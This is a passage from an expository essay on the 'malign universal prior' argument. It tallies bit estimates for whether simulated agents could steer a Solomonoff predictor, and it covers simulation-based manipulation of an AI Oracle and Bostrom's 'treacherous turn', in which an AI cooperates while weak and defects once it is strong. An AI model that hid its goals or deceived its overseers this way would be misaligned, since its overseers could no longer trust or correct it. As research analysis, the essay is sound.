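A fairer comparison pools the intended models of all the important streams. Their weights add up to at most one, so the inequality applies to them as a group and implies that their average length is at least the average of log₂(1/q(x)). The manipulators need log₂(1/q(x)) + a bits, so the result guarantees only that they need at most a bits more than the intended models on average. They need fewer on average if the intended models use more than a bits to distinguish the streams that matter from everything else a program could read. That is plausible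 if finding a camera takes hundreds of bits, but the inequality does not show it.

The average also depends on the agents' values. If a decision matters greatly to the user but not to the agents, its q(x) is tiny, and the guarantee provides almost no assurance about it.

### Xu's figures in bits

Xu puts numbers on the two ways of narrowing the list. The agents might care only about universes whose reference machine gives them a large weight, and Xu, while unsure, considers one in a million to one in a billion a reasonable guess for the share of universes that qualify. Xu also supposes, as a conservative figure, that one decision in a thousand is important. In bits, these come to:

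| What the agents require | Share of streams left | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|
| A reference machine that favours them | 1 in a million to 1 in a billion | 20 to 30 |
| An important decision | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Both | 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion | 30 to 40 |

If the manipulators would otherwise be 25 bits behind the intended model in the case of P and Q, this puts them 5 to 15 bits ahead. The predictor then predicts a 1 with probability between 97% and 99.997%. If they would otherwise be 50 bits behind, they stay 10 to 20 bits behind and the forecast hardly changes.

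Multiplying the two fractions assumes that they are independent, which they might not be. A civilisation facing an important decision may pick its reference machine with unusual care, perhaps because it has thought of manipulators. Machines that favour any given universe would then be rarer among important decisions than among trivial ones. That would shorten both the list of good targets and the description needed to pick out each one, but it would also make the user in question less likely to be on the list.

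Xu counts only the savings among decisions that already use the prior. The savings are larger when counted from every place in the universe that a program could read. A contributor to LessWrong wrote in 2020 that a straightforward description of our observations would probably take more than 10,000 bits, while the laws of physics alone would take a few hundred. The rest would specify our position in space and time, a way of reading the input, and, on the view that quantum mechanics splits history into many branches, our branch. Agents save many of the bits that specify position, for example by considering only planets where life develops. They save fewer on the branch. If the committee meets in a vast number of branches and each produces a slightly different sensor record, the agents also have to choose among those records.

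### Whether importance has a short description

So far the agents have competed with a program that finds the sensor by its position. A program might instead find the sensor by its importance, without needing any agents.

A reader raised an early version of this objection under Mikulik's post, arguing that an agent who deceives a user about a string S has to know S, so a description of the agent must include everything needed to specify S, on top of the agent's own complexity. Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that the agent does not need to have S built in. It can draw at random from the strings it wants to influence, and if one string in a quadrillion is important enough, drawing only from those saves about 50 bits, the base-2 logarithm of a quadrillion.

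The reader responded that if predicting S is far more useful than the complexity of S would suggest, there must be a simple reason for this, and that reason should itself provide a short way of computing S. The reader also held that only simple processes occur often enough to be worth predicting. The reply to this last claim was that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is no simpler than any other place on Earth, but it is more important, and a predictor that weighted places by importance would already gain the 50 bits.

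The remaining question is how many bits it takes to specify importance. In the reply, a program must express the property that people's predictions about S, made with this particular universal prior, matter a great deal. It must also identify the prior as whichever one people actually use in the world that contains S, because there are so many possible languages that spelling the prior out would take too many bits. According to the reply, this is unlikely to take fewer bits than specifying some feature of a universe that life can control, but it might, depending on the constants.

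Another participant accepted that agents would account for most of the weight on such strings but did not know which way they would influence the prediction. Some would promote S and others an alternative, and the argument doesn't establish which group is larger. The participant concluded that either way, the prior would no longer carry meaningful information about the user's world.

Importance seems harder to define in a program than in English. Cohen remarks that Christiano described the anthropic update quite briefly, but Christiano was writing for readers who already know what a decision is. A program has to recognise decisions in the raw states of unfamiliar universes. Agents evolve this ability, so the program that computes their universe does not have to specify it. Cohen is right, though, that a narrow category can be simpler to define than a wide one that includes it. For example,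 a search for primes is probably shorter to write than a search for numbers with fewer than six factors. The rarity of important streams therefore does not show that their description is long.

### Cohen's estimates

Cohen imagines a program that samples other programs according to the universal prior and keeps those that resemble a world where someone uses that prior to make a decision. It then outputs the data that the predictor receives in that world. This program makes the anthropic update as well as the agents do, but it contains no one waiting for a chance to deviate.

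Christiano had anticipated such a rival in the original post. He argued that describing a universal prior inside itself takes far more bits than describing a universe with agents, since even the simplest interpreters are much more complicated than the simplest universes. Cohen thinks this complexity counts against the agents too, because they can draw up their list only if their universe supports general computation. Cohen concludes that universes whose contents organise themselves into simple computations should be at least as common as universes that produce advanced life. This argument is not fully convincing, because a universe that can support any computation still needs something to make it run this particular one and send the result to an output channel. In the agents' universe, the agents do this because they want to influence predictors.

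Cohen's 15 bits for the decision to imitate and 5 for the decision to deviate belong to a longer list, which gives a number for each step:

| Step | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10 to 50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 | 10 to 30 |
| They guess a channel they can control | 40 | 18 to 150 |
| They decide to imitate the data behind important predictions | 15 | 8 to 35 |
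| They decide to deviate | 5 | 1 to 12 |
| Total for manipulators | 96 | |
| A program that makes the anthropic update directly | 30 | 18 to 100 |

Both the manipulators and the direct program still have to single out the committee's stream among the important ones. They use the same distribution to do this, so log₂(1/q(x)) appears on both sides and cancels. On Cohen's central estimates, the direct program is 66 bits shorter, so it has about 7 × 10^19 times the manipulators' weight, and the predictor assigns almost no probability to a 1.

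Christiano points out that, because of this cancellation, the agents control practically every important prediction if printing what agents wrote is simpler than sampling an important prediction, and at most a tiny fraction if it is more complicated. The same comparison therefore determines whether the agents control the predictions of nearly all users, except those whose own intended model is shorter than both.

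Christiano rejects the way Cohen adds up the first three steps. Cohen lets the direct program search many universes for important predictors, but makes the manipulators depend on one universe and one arbitrary output rule. A program could just as well search many universes for a pattern that agents would create so that the program would find it. Every search for important predictors that Christiano can think of has a simpler counterpart of this kind. Searching for such a pattern would also make most of the fourth step unnecessary, because the pattern would rarely appear unless someone had already decided to send a message.

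This suggestion led Cohen to lower the third estimate to 25 bits, which reduces the manipulators' total to 81 bits, still 51 more than the direct program. But Cohen also offered a very preliminary guess that a search for deliberate messages and a search for important data streams are within 8 to 15 bits of each other in length. This puts the two sides much closer than the table does. If the search for messages is the shorter one, as Christiano expects, and the search for important streams takes 30 bits, the search for messages takes 15 to 22. Adding 15 bits for the decision to imitate and 5 for the decision to deviate gives 35 to 42, so the manipulators need 5 to 12 bits more than the direct program. If Christiano is right that the 15 bits for the decision to imitate mostly drop out, they need up to 10 bits fewer.

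Cohen's own numbers thus support either conclusion, depending on one disputed item that Cohen and Christiano did not settle. Christiano summarized Cohen's view as being that the difference may be small enough for another 10 to 30 bits to matter, and Cohen agreed with the summary.

### Giving the predictor the same information

In *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, Jessica Taylor explains that the agents can make the anthropic update because they can use the fact that somebody is feeding this string to a predictor with this prior. Solomonoff induction cannot use this fact, because the predictor receives only the bits in the string, and a program gains no weight for computing a universe in which the string is fed to a predictor. Taylor suggests that a "naturalised" form of induction, which treats the predictor as part of the world it predicts, might make the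 update itself.

Manipulators would then need a different method. Taylor supposes that alien civilisations guess the committee's record, build their own naturalised predictors, and feed them that record followed by bits the aliens choose. If the real record exists once and the aliens have made 999 copies, a predictor that can't tell which of the thousand it has been fed assigns the aliens' bits a probability of 99.9%. The aliens could make physical copies instead of simulations, by using some of their galaxies to build "zoos", real planets like those where life evolves naturally, and influencing what the person in the sealed room there says.

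Taylor then considers weighting each predictor by how much of the universe its decisions affect. If the committee's civilisation will affect a million times as much as each zoo planet, the 999 copies together count for about a thousandth as much as the original. But someone has to choose the measure of importance before the predictor has learned anything about the universe. If the measure overrates some worthless region of space, the aliens can make their copies look important by giving that region to the zoos. Taylor is pessimistic about getting the measure right in advance, and reports that Christiano was too.

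A comment under Taylor's post suggests that an agent with the correct goals would not need an explicit measure, because it would care most about the case in which its choices achieve most. The commenter concedes that this only moves the problem to the choice of goals. The comment also proposes giving the intended model the anthropic update indirectly, by letting programs refer to the AI's own source code while adding almost nothing to their length. A program could then compute the universe, find where this code is running and print what it receives. If the code is a million bits long and appears only once, a short instruction to search for it replaces a long description of the sensor's position. The designers might also supply a model of physics, or the rule for reading the camera, in the same way.

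This would help against agents who rely on the intended model's long search for its camera, but not against zoos, which contain the same code.

### The language the predictor uses

The 2020 post on LessWrong divides the anthropic update into two parts. The importance update is what the agents gain by considering only predictors that people use for important decisions. The lexical update is what they gain by knowing which reference machine the user has chosen.

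Most of the weight in the user's prior goes to universes with short descriptions on the user's machine, U′, so any manipulators who matter to this user live in such a universe. They can find out that their universe has a short description on U′ and concentrate on users of U′. A program that searches directly for important predictors would have to contain a description of U′ to do the same.

The post's author at first believed that agents who gain this advantage by recognising U′ would also care less about the user, and that the two effects would cancel out. Suppose that agents care more about universes they regard as simple, and that the user's universe has a short description on another machine, U. Agents whose own universe has a short description on U′ would then care most about universes with short descriptions on U′, which may not include the user's. The more bits it takes to describe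 U on U′, the less these agents would care about the user.

Christiano replied by comparing what each side has to specify. Specifying the user's universe adds its length on U′ both for agents who sample universes by that length and for the direct program. The agents then go straight to people who use U′ for prediction, whereas the direct program still has to narrow down to important predictions and then to those made with U′. He could not find a program on either side that depended on how simple the user's universe is on U.

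The author conceded the point and restated the argument. Suppose that a short program Q(X, Y) lists every place where somebody uses machine Y for prediction, weighted by its effect on universes that are simple on X. With all lengths measured on U′, the direct program needs

K(U) + K(U′) + K(user | Q),

where K(U) and K(U′) are the lengths of the two machines' descriptions and K(user | Q) is the number of bits it takes to find the user in the resulting list. Getting agents to care about universes that are simple on U also takes K(U) bits, but the agents need no description of U′. They save K(U′) bits, and the author added a note at the top of the post saying that the lexical update seems to be real after all.

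The saving is limited, however, because the direct program can leave out the description of U′ and list important predictors on every machine. Some of its weight then goes to predictors that use other machines. If one in a million to one in a billion of the listed predictors use U′, the penalty is 20 to 30 bits, however long a full description of U′ would be. Even if Cohen's estimate for the direct program ignored this penalty, adding it would bring the total to 50 to 60 bits, and the manipulators would still be 21 to 46 bits behind on his itemised figures. The lexical update is large enough to decide close comparisons, such as the one between searches for messages and searches for important streams, but not to overturn the rest of his table.

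### Choosing the language at random

If manipulators benefit from knowing the reference machine, the user could try to hide it. Xu suggests making the choice of machine depend on very precise historical data. Agents would then have to simulate the user's history in great detail to learn which machine was chosen. If they couldn't, no civilisation would know whether the choice benefits it, and all of them might lose interest in the decision.

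Suppose the committee's civilisation uses 20 bits of old measurements to pick one of about a million machines, and some universe has a short program on only one of them. The universe's inhabitants can't tell whether the civilisation will pick that machine, so the committee's stream is a million times less attractive to them than if they knew it would. The stream therefore gets a millionth of the share of q that it would otherwise get, which adds 20 bits to their description. This cancels the lower end of Xu's 20 to 30 bits for the machine. The 10 bits for importance remain, because the inhabitants still know that the decision matters.

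Hiding the choice of machine helps only if the candidate machines differ a good deal. If each has an interpreter of at most 5 bits for every other, a universe's weight varies by a factor of at most 32 between machines, and hiding the choice gains almost nothing. But a wide range of machines may include some that are bad for other reasons. Leike and Hutter show this for AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses its actions using a universal prior. For any computable policy, they construct a prior that makes AIXI nearly certain that departing from the policy will bring it zero reward forever, much like the empty threat that Filan mentions. AIXI then follows the policy as long as the rewards it expects do not fall too close to zero. A user who only predicts is safer, because changing the machine changes the bound on the number of errors only by a constant, though that constant may be large if the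 choice is unlucky.

Xu says the proposal assumes that civilisations favoured by different machines do not cooperate, and that precise histories are hard to simulate. If the civilisations did cooperate, each could promote the others' interests wherever it was favoured, and the group would have a reason to target the committee whichever machine the measurements selected. The second assumption may not be true in every universe.

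The second assumption limits how much the proposal can add. Agents who follow the user's history closely enough to reproduce the sensor record can probably read the old measurements as well. They can then recover the 20 bits by keeping only the histories in which the measurements select a machine that favours them. Agents who can't read the measurements probably can't reproduce the faces and handwriting in the sensor record either, in which case the user was already safe from them.

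## Whether the agents could know enough about the predictor's world

To choose targets, the agents have to find the user's civilisation, follow its history as far as the sealed room and work out what will depend on the forecast. In 2024 the blogger nostalgebraist argued that they can't, because no program can compute the universal prior. Agents inside a program therefore cannot simulate anyone who uses the prior, so it is unclear what they would look for when searching for such users.

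### Two kinds of universe

The exact value of M(x) depends on every program that will ever print x. Some programs run for a very long time before they print anything, and no general method can tell which ones eventually will. nostalgebraist therefore considers two kinds of universe that the agents might search. In the first, physics allows hypercomputation, computation that no Turing machine can carry out. People there could have a device that gives exact values of M, but agents inside an ordinary program cannot simulate such a universe. In the second, an ordinary program can compute everything that happens. The agents can simulate these universes, but the people in them have at best a computable substitute for the prior.

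The agents can affect the exact prior, because their own programs are terms in the sum, but they can't watch anyone use it and so can't tell which changes would benefit them. They can watch people use a substitute, but what they print may have no effect on it, and nostalgebraist expects that it won't. People adopt a prediction method because it gives useful answers in the time they have, so a successful method favours fast programs. It would pass over a program that computes a universe full of irrelevant galaxies and prints nothing useful until life has evolved. The ways a practical method differs from the ideal would therefore systematically disadvantage the manipulators.

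The objection is weaker than it looks for a civilisation that owns the exact device. The agents can follow the civilisation's history until it asks the device about P and Q. They can't compute the answer, but the civilisation will then run either P or Q. The agents can simulate both histories and flip a coin to decide which one to continue. Each decision adds one bit to their description.

The intended model faces the same difficulty. One reviewer of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* points out that the predictor's guarantees cover only worlds that a program can compute, which excludes any world whose events depend on a Solomonoff inductor. Once the civilisation has acted on the device's answers, the intended model also needs those answers as extra bits, so the penalty roughly cancels. This assumes that the device is the only thing in the user's universe that a program can't compute.

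### A simulation that never catches up

If the substitute does run the agents' program, there is a different problem. To simulate the user, the agents must then simulate the user's computer, which computes the agents' universe, which contains their simulation of the user, and so on. Each layer is slower than the one around it, because the outer layer also has to compute everything else it contains.

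Suppose the predictor reads the agents' output channel at step t of their universe. They start their simulation at step t₀, and the copy of their universe inside it advances one step for every s steps of their own. They then see the reading take place in the copy at step

t₀ + st,

which is later than t whenever s is greater than 1. If s is a million and the reading takes place at step 10^15, they see it at about step 10^21. As nostalgebraist puts the difficulty, they would find that the moment they hoped to control lay in their own distant past.

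nostalgebraist mentions a partial way out. Agents who discover that somebody has used a channel once can guess that somebody will use it again. It is much harder for them to decide what to write there, because they have to forecast the affairs of another civilisation far beyond the point their simulation has reached.

For a single decision, however, the agents need only the sensor record and a preference between P and Q, both of which they can get from the civilisation's history up to the question. They don't need to see the reading. They can stop the simulation before the user's computer starts on their own universe. If a trigger pattern starts the output channel, they can finish their research before they produce the trigger. The regress matters more when they want to influence a long series of decisions, each of which depends on earlier forecasts.

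A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggests that the agents could live in the future of the user's own universe, where they would need no simulation. The record of the sealed room would exist there too, and a later civilisation could find it in the archives and copy it to a simple output channel. These agents would know every face and line of handwriting, as well as which program their ancestors ran. If their ancestors ran P, descendants who print a 1 are trying to bring about a history in which they may not exist. Descendants of a civilisation that ran Q have the opposite interest, so each answer could produce people who want to confirm it.

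Loops of this kind also came up in the discussion of reflective oracles, the imaginary devices that would let agents and users simulate one another. The critic who expected only noise compared a universe that contradicts the oracle's forecast to a time traveller who kills his grandfather, since the oracle can give a consistent answer only by choosing at random. If the universe does whatever the oracle predicts, many answers are consistent, and the oracle's definition doesn't determine which one it gives. Another participant replied that even this could carry a message. If the agents have 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent, the oracle has narrowed the choice by 99 bits. The critic asked for a formal model, and nobody produced one. nostalgebraist adds that a prior over machines with such an oracle is a different mathematical object from the universal prior, so results about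 the first might not apply to the second.

### Knowing without simulating

The most common reply to nostalgebraist is that agents can understand a predictor without simulating it. One commenter imagines a government that recruits ten experts to advise it on a decision. An expert who wants to sway the outcome can guess which signals the officials will trust and where the other nine experts are weak, without having to clone them or the government.

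Someone objected that the other nine can make the same guesses, so the expert has to reason about all ten at once. The commenter answered that this is an ordinary game where everyone moves at the same time, and the best player usually wins. A third participant described a puzzle in which several people must find the volume of a pyramid, each with different measurements. Someone good at geometry can work out which of the others can solve it exactly, and what limits the rest can put on the answer, without knowing how they think. This works only if nobody makes mistakes, since otherwise how each person thinks matters again.

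These examples reflect a disagreement about idealisation. The commenter with the experts thinks it is reasonable to pretend that the agents have the exact prior, because they would try to approximate it well and the remaining error would be small. nostalgebraist answers that small errors can have large effects. When air flows over a wing, a very thin layer next to the surface behaves differently from the rest, and a theory that leaves this layer out gets the forces wrong. Similarly, an approximate predictor inside a simulated universe may itself simulate agents who use an even rougher approximation, and so on. The outermost predictor's forecast may depend on how this series ends, which the idealised version leaves out.

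The commenter agreed that this was the crux but expected the errors to be harmless. Some chess programs simulate random moves by both players beyond a certain depth and still play quite well. However, a chess program's designer learns from the results of games whether this shortcut works, whereas a civilisation that writes to an output channel never learns whether its model of the user was good enough.

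nostalgebraist also doubts that anything inside a search could understand the search well enough to steer it, because then the rest of the search would be unnecessary. The reply is that some methods solve a problem far more efficiently than others. A program that steers the predictor has to reason more efficiently than the predictor does, which is possible as long as the predictor wastes some of its computation. If a predictor used its resources perfectly, no program inside it could do this.

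### Approximations that disagree

A computer can approximate the prior by running the first program for one step, the first two for two steps and so on, adding 2^(−ℓ) to a string's total whenever a program of ℓ bits prints it. The totals never exceed the true values and approach them in the limit. nostalgebraist answers that the user can never tell how far the totals still have to rise. After a century of computing, they may favour a 0 by a thousand to one, and the next day a short program that has printed nothing so far may print the sensor record followed by a 1.

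Sampling doesn't solve the problem either. A machine that runs on random coin flips prints strings with exactly the probabilities in the prior. But to make a forecast, the user has to keep only the runs that reproduce the record. If the shortest explanation of the record takes 5,000 bits, roughly one run in 2^5,000 reproduces it.

Neth shows that even good approximations may never agree with one another. The proof uses a 1963 argument by Hilary Putnam. Suppose p is a computable method that gives a probability to each possible next bit, and D is the sequence built by always choosing the bit to which p gives the lower probability. Since p never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, the probability it gives to the first n bits of D is at most 2^(−n), which shrinks to zero as n grows. D is computable because p is, so every computable method gives some computable sequence a probability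 that shrinks to zero, which the exact prior never does.

A second method, p′, has its own blind spot, which may be a different sequence. Neth combines this with Nielsen and Stewart's 2018 result that if p gives some probability to an event that p′ rules out, p must also give some probability to the two methods moving towards complete disagreement as they see the same data. The differences between exact universal priors, by contrast, almost surely disappear in the long run.

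The agents therefore need to know more about the user. If users had exact priors, the agents would need to know only their reference machines. If users only approximate their priors, the agents also need to know how each user does so, since what they learn about one may not hold for another. Suppose a million methods are in equal use and a particular message would change the predictions of only one. Picking out the users of that method adds about 20 bits to the agents' description. However, Neth shows only that permanent disagreement is possible. A million methods could still respond to the same message in the same way.

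### When running time counts

nostalgebraist's claim that practical methods prefer fast programs also bears on priors that penalise running time. Xu discusses the speed prior, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A program that runs for T steps loses log₂ T bits, so Xu suggests that universes with agents in them might lose a good deal of weight. The agents have to evolve, take control of their universe, learn its laws and simulate other universes before they print anything useful.

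This penalty puts the agents at less of a disadvantage than it seems to, because an intended model that computes the user's universe from its beginning incurs it too. If a computer needed only one step for each cubic metre of our observable universe in each second of its history, it would need about 1.6 × 10^98 steps, which is a penalty of roughly 330 bits. If the agents' universe has to run a million times longer, its penalty is only 20 bits larger, and if it has to run a billion billion times longer, 60 bits larger. The penalty mainly favours programs that compute no universe at all. A model of the sealed room alone could be 250 bits longer than a program for the whole universe and still score 50 bits better overall if it took 2^300 times fewer steps.

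A strict limit on computation is more restrictive than a logarithmic penalty. One commenter on Wyeth's post prefers to consider only programs up to a certain length that finish within a certain time, and to weight them all equally. This predictor is computable, and its total loss still exceeds that of any sufficiently fast program by at most that program's length in bits. Another participant objected that the time limit excludes our own universe as a hypothesis, because computing it takes far too long. On this view, the predictor would work only because its search had found a program that was itself a good general predictor, and such a program might have goals of its own. The first commenter wasn't troubled, because scientists also rely on approximations instead of computing the universe.

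Xu reports a related argument by Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher. A fast way to sort images may be to search for a neural network and then use it. Finding a network that wastes no time might take longer than using it would save, so the fastest overall solution can include a network that does unnecessary computation. Penalties on running time therefore don't guarantee that the selected program contains nothing with plans of its own, although such a network is very different from a civilisation in another universe.

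Civilisations of that kind seem to pose no threat to users who make forecasts by running programs. A commenter under Xu's post estimates that if every atom in the universe could test one program per Planck time (about 5 × 10^(−44) seconds), 10^110 years of testing would cover only programs of up to about 800 bits. This estimate assumes that each test takes a single Planck time, but a program containing a civilisation would need an enormous number of steps. Someone in nostalgebraist's discussion concluded that such programs contribute exactly zero to any approximation we could feasibly run, but would contribute to one run in a universe with vastly more computing power. Users with ordinary computers are exposed only if they reason about what the prior contains, as Christiano's analysts do.

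### When nobody acts on the prior

Such users may be rare. In the 2018 clarification, Mikulik doubts that anyone would act on the true prior, except perhaps an AI that reasoned about it in the abstract and was too naive to worry about manipulation. If the agents expect nobody to use the prior, they have little reason to spend resources on manipulating it, though Mikulik allows that a few might do so by mistake.

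A participant in nostalgebraist's discussion said the naive user could be an AI with a separate module that estimates which computable universe the AI is probably in. The module may use abstract argument instead of simulation, but the AI acts on its answer without checking whether somebody arranged that answer.

nostalgebraist replied that this puts users and manipulators in the same position. Both live in computable universes and want to know which one. Deception uses resources, and it turns every civilisation's reasoning about its own location into a trap, so civilisations that think alike should all refrain. Breaking ranks wouldn't help, since a user who reasons only about what civilisations generally do never notices a single exception. The participant accepted most of this but thought that the peace would come from caution, with everyone aware of the danger and nobody trusting the prior.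 nostalgebraist thought it at least possible that everyone would trust the prior and nobody would abuse it.

Neither avoiding the prior nor trusting it looks secure. If everybody avoids it out of caution, the manipulators give up, and users return because the prior is safe again. If everybody trusts it, a civilisation that no longer needs the prior can exploit them at little risk to itself. The civilisation in Christiano's story has worked out all its physics, so it has less to lose than a young one if this kind of reasoning becomes unreliable. Xu's suggestion that civilisations might jointly avoid the prior has the same weakness, because their need for it changes as they age.

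### The Holy One and the milkmaid

Kosoy thinks these doubts focus too much on Solomonoff induction. In a review of Xu's post, she tells a story about a being who wakes without memories in a chalk circle, surrounded by seven wizards. They call it the Holy One and explain that creatures from the Abyss will soon break into their world. The summoning spell has given the Holy One great intelligence and a desire to help whoever summoned it.

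The Holy One soon understands the world well enough to save it, but it can't see why it should be the Holy One and not one of the wizards, a milkmaid in a nearby village or some water in the sea. To answer this, it develops what Kosoy calls metacosmology, a theory of which simple universes produce intelligent life and what the resulting civilisations tend to want. It can't predict any one civilisation in detail, but it can estimate general tendencies, and it finds that many would like to simulate a world like this one from the Holy One's point of view. Although the simulation hypothesis doesn't explain the world's laws especially well, it explains very well why the Holy One is at the centre of events. So the Holy One concludes that the simulators are its true summoners and sets about doing what they want.

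The Holy One never computes a universal prior or runs another universe. Kosoy says the argument needs only a preference for simple explanations, enough intelligence to work out metacosmology, and hypotheses that describe what one particular observer will see. She calls this last feature Cartesianism, and it means every hypothesis has to explain why the observer is where it is. nostalgebraist's objection is much weaker here, because the simulators and their target both reason in general terms. But the argument now depends entirely on metacosmology, for which nobody has any data.

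Simulators who want to influence the world would simulate the reasoner whose decision matters, so a milkmaid with the same intelligence and theory as the Holy One would find the hypothesis less convincing. Suppose they run 99 simulations from the Holy One's point of view and none from hers. If the Holy One counts each simulation as equal to the original, it should be 99% sure that it is in one, while she has no such reason to doubt her surroundings. In the example of the two programs, a civilisation that asks about P and Q is in the Holy One's position, and a family that wants a weather forecast for a picnic is in the milkmaid's. The people who supervise a powerful AI therefore can't check its conclusion by asking whether they find it convincing themselves.

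One commenter found it hard to imagine being more than 95% sure of any such argument, and doubted that metacosmology could ever persuade a human to stab a family member. Kosoy answered that it might, if the human became convinced that the simulators would send the whole family to heaven if the stabbing happened and to hell if it didn't. She compared this to surgery, in which people cut others open to help them, and added that some people do counterintuitive things because they believe in a god who will send them to heaven or hell. She attributed the commenter's doubt to not knowing any metacosmology, and asked what a physicist should think if the theory explained the exact value of a physical constant that nothing else could explain. Such an explanation would be real evidence. Without it, the argument explains only the observer's position, and a reasoner that doesn't demand an explanation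 for its position has no reason to accept the argument.

It is also unclear how the Holy One could learn what the simulators want. A commenter on Wyeth's post argues that the simulation hypothesis is compatible with any values, so you can't infer anything about the simulators from being in a simulation. Wyeth replies that if one simple universe outweighs the others, its inhabitants have definite values, though they may be very hard to work out. If there are several such universes, their values might still have something in common.

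### The Oracle and the war

David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, likewise holds that the argument depends little on Solomonoff induction. In his example, humanity has built a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory. Humanity asks the Oracle how likely its President is to approve of the outcome in ten years if humanity goes to war, and how likely if it gives in. By any normal calculation humanity would win the war, and the demands are unjust and burdensome. But the Oracle takes into account Nick Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a simulation, and begins to question its own situation.

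Some invented numbers show how this could reverse the Oracle's advice. Suppose that outside a simulation, the President would be 95% likely to approve of a war and 10% likely to approve of giving in. Suppose also that the Oracle gives a 90% chance to being in a simulation run by someone who wants humanity to give in, and that the President there would be 5% likely to approve of a war and 95% likely to approve of giving in.

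| | War | Giving in |
|---|---|---|
| Approval outside a simulation | 95% | 10% |
| Approval in a manipulator's simulation | 5% | 95% |
| The Oracle's forecast | 14% | 86.5% |

The Oracle has answered honestly, and humanity gives in to demands it should have refused. With these figures, giving in looks better once the Oracle assigns a probability of more than about 49% to manipulative simulations.

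In this version, the simulators don't need to simulate anyone who uses an uncomputable prior. They could live later in the same universe or in another one with ordinary computers. But the Oracle has to believe that many simulators exist and that most of them want to change its answer. A commenter, apparently Matolcsi, defends the ordinary simulation argument as fairly strong but has little confidence that most simulations containing the Oracle would exist to influence it. If historians ran most of them to find out what really happened, the simulated war would usually go like the real one, and the Oracle's advice wouldn't change.

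The simulators also have to reproduce what the Oracle sees, including chance details they cannot know. Participants in a separate forum discussion about persuading an AI that it might be in a simulation disagreed about how much this matters. If the AI's observations contain N bits determined by chance, simulators who guess will match them in only one simulation out of 2^N. One participant concluded that the AI can be almost certain it is not in a simulation. Another replied that the hypothesis that the AI is in the real world has the same problem, because the real history was also only one of 2^N that might have happened.

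If both are right about their side of the comparison, the simulators' only disadvantage is that they predict chance events less well than the laws of physics do. Suppose the laws of physics give the AI's history a probability of 2^(−100) and the simulators' guesses give it 2^(−120). The simulators' ignorance then adds only 20 bits to their description, because the physical description also needs 100 bits to specify the history. In a universe without chance, the laws and a short starting condition fix every detail, so if the simulators have to guess at 100 bits of detail, their ignorance adds all 100.

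Another comment under Matolcsi's post recommends that the people who consult the Oracle compare expected values instead of relying on raw probabilities. A tiny simulation may change what the Oracle believes about its location, but little that humanity cares about happens inside the simulation. If the simulators offer something valuable enough to change the comparison, they are proposing a deal, and the comment accepts that a fair deal should influence the decision. This approach resembles Christiano's suggestion that users judge policies by their consequences, and it also requires the user to know what it values.

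### Wyeth's change of mind

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes why it no longer seems right to Wyeth that the universal prior is simply reasoning well. On that earlier view, if the prior gives serious weight to being in a simulation, then so should we, and the prior has not been attacked. But people know that whoever makes predictions about their universe is part of it. Solomonoff induction doesn't assume this, so it assigns low probability to its data coming from a sensor attached to a computer on an inhabited planet, when they might have come from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust. Hypotheses involving manipulators can then gain weight by explaining why the data come from such a sensor.

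Wyeth calls the user's universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria. Wei Dai, whose argument the post quotes, supposes that both have the same laws of physics, so that only their starting conditions differ. The comparison is then between

user's starting conditions + directions to the user's planet

and

manipulators' starting conditions + directions to one of their simulations.

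The shared laws cancel out of the comparison. Dai expects the simulations to win because there could be a trillion of them, each containing hidden machines that intervene at crucial moments. Wyeth instead argues from the anthropic update. Because the manipulators simulate only decision makers, the update gives them most of the information needed to locate the user's planet, with almost no added complexity.

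Wyeth then limits how large this advantage can be. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so anyone who has described Adversaria can describe intelligence in a few more bits. The ordinary explanation can use this description to find inhabited planets in the user's universe. If Adversaria's physics takes 200 bits to describe, and turning what happens there into a test for intelligence takes 20 more, the ordinary explanation needs at most 220 bits to do what targeting does for the manipulators. The manipulators' explanation already includes the 200 bits for their physics, so they are at most 20 bits ahead on this point. The 20-bit figure is invented, and a test that works under unfamiliar physics could take many more. A program that finds planets this way is close to Cohen's program, which looks for important predictions directly, so this step depends on the same unsettled question about how long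 such a search program must be.

Another of Wyeth's reservations is that life in Adversaria probably has to evolve quickly, because specifying a very late moment may take a long description. The program could instead wait until intelligent life appears, but it would then need a definition of intelligence, which it could use to find the user without simulating Adversaria. Xu answers that some enormous numbers have short descriptions, but this helps only if life is ready at one of the moments those numbers specify.

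The user's universe also has to be computable and preferably simple, since otherwise the manipulators need far more simulations to cover it. They need a great deal of computing power even then, and they have to care about universes they can't reach. Wyeth suspects that caring about such universes is a philosophical mistake. The user also has to reason about Adversaria, which is hard and perhaps always approximate. Even if all this goes well for the manipulators, Wyeth doesn't expect them to start with a drastic lead, and he expects their weight in the prediction to fall slowly as decisions pass without interference.

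Wyeth compares the argument to telling someone who believes mind and matter are separate that it would be very surprising to be a thinking being rather than a rock, unless a thinking being had created the universe and took a personal interest. Most people would not start obeying the creator because of this argument. Wyeth now believes that Solomonoff induction would give such reasoning more weight than we do, but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice, and is unsure whether the question matters outside theory. A robot in our universe would have to use an approximation of Solomonoff induction, and the argument may not apply to it. *Malign Prior Arguments*, a LessWrong index last edited in February 2026, lists no post on the subject later than Wyeth's from April 2025.

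## When the agents would stop predicting accurately

As long as the manipulators print what the sensor records, the civilisation gets the same forecasts it would have got without them, so its decisions don't change. To have any influence, they must at some point print a false bit. Once the predictor learns the true bit, it discards every program that printed the false one, so the manipulators have to choose carefully when to print it.

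### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He describes an AI whose goals conflict with those of its developers. While it is weak, it cooperates, because the developers would otherwise shut it down or alter it. Once it is too strong to stop, it pursues its own goals. The developers learn little from its good behaviour while it is weak, since a friendly AI would behave the same way.

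Bostrom's AI gets stronger while it waits and loses nothing by striking, but the manipulators' only power over the user is their weight in the prediction. Their share of the weight grows whenever they print a correct bit and some other program prints a wrong one, and they use it up when they lie. They also can't watch the user and wait for a good moment to lie. They have to work out when to do it by studying the user's history, possibly before their output channel has printed anything.

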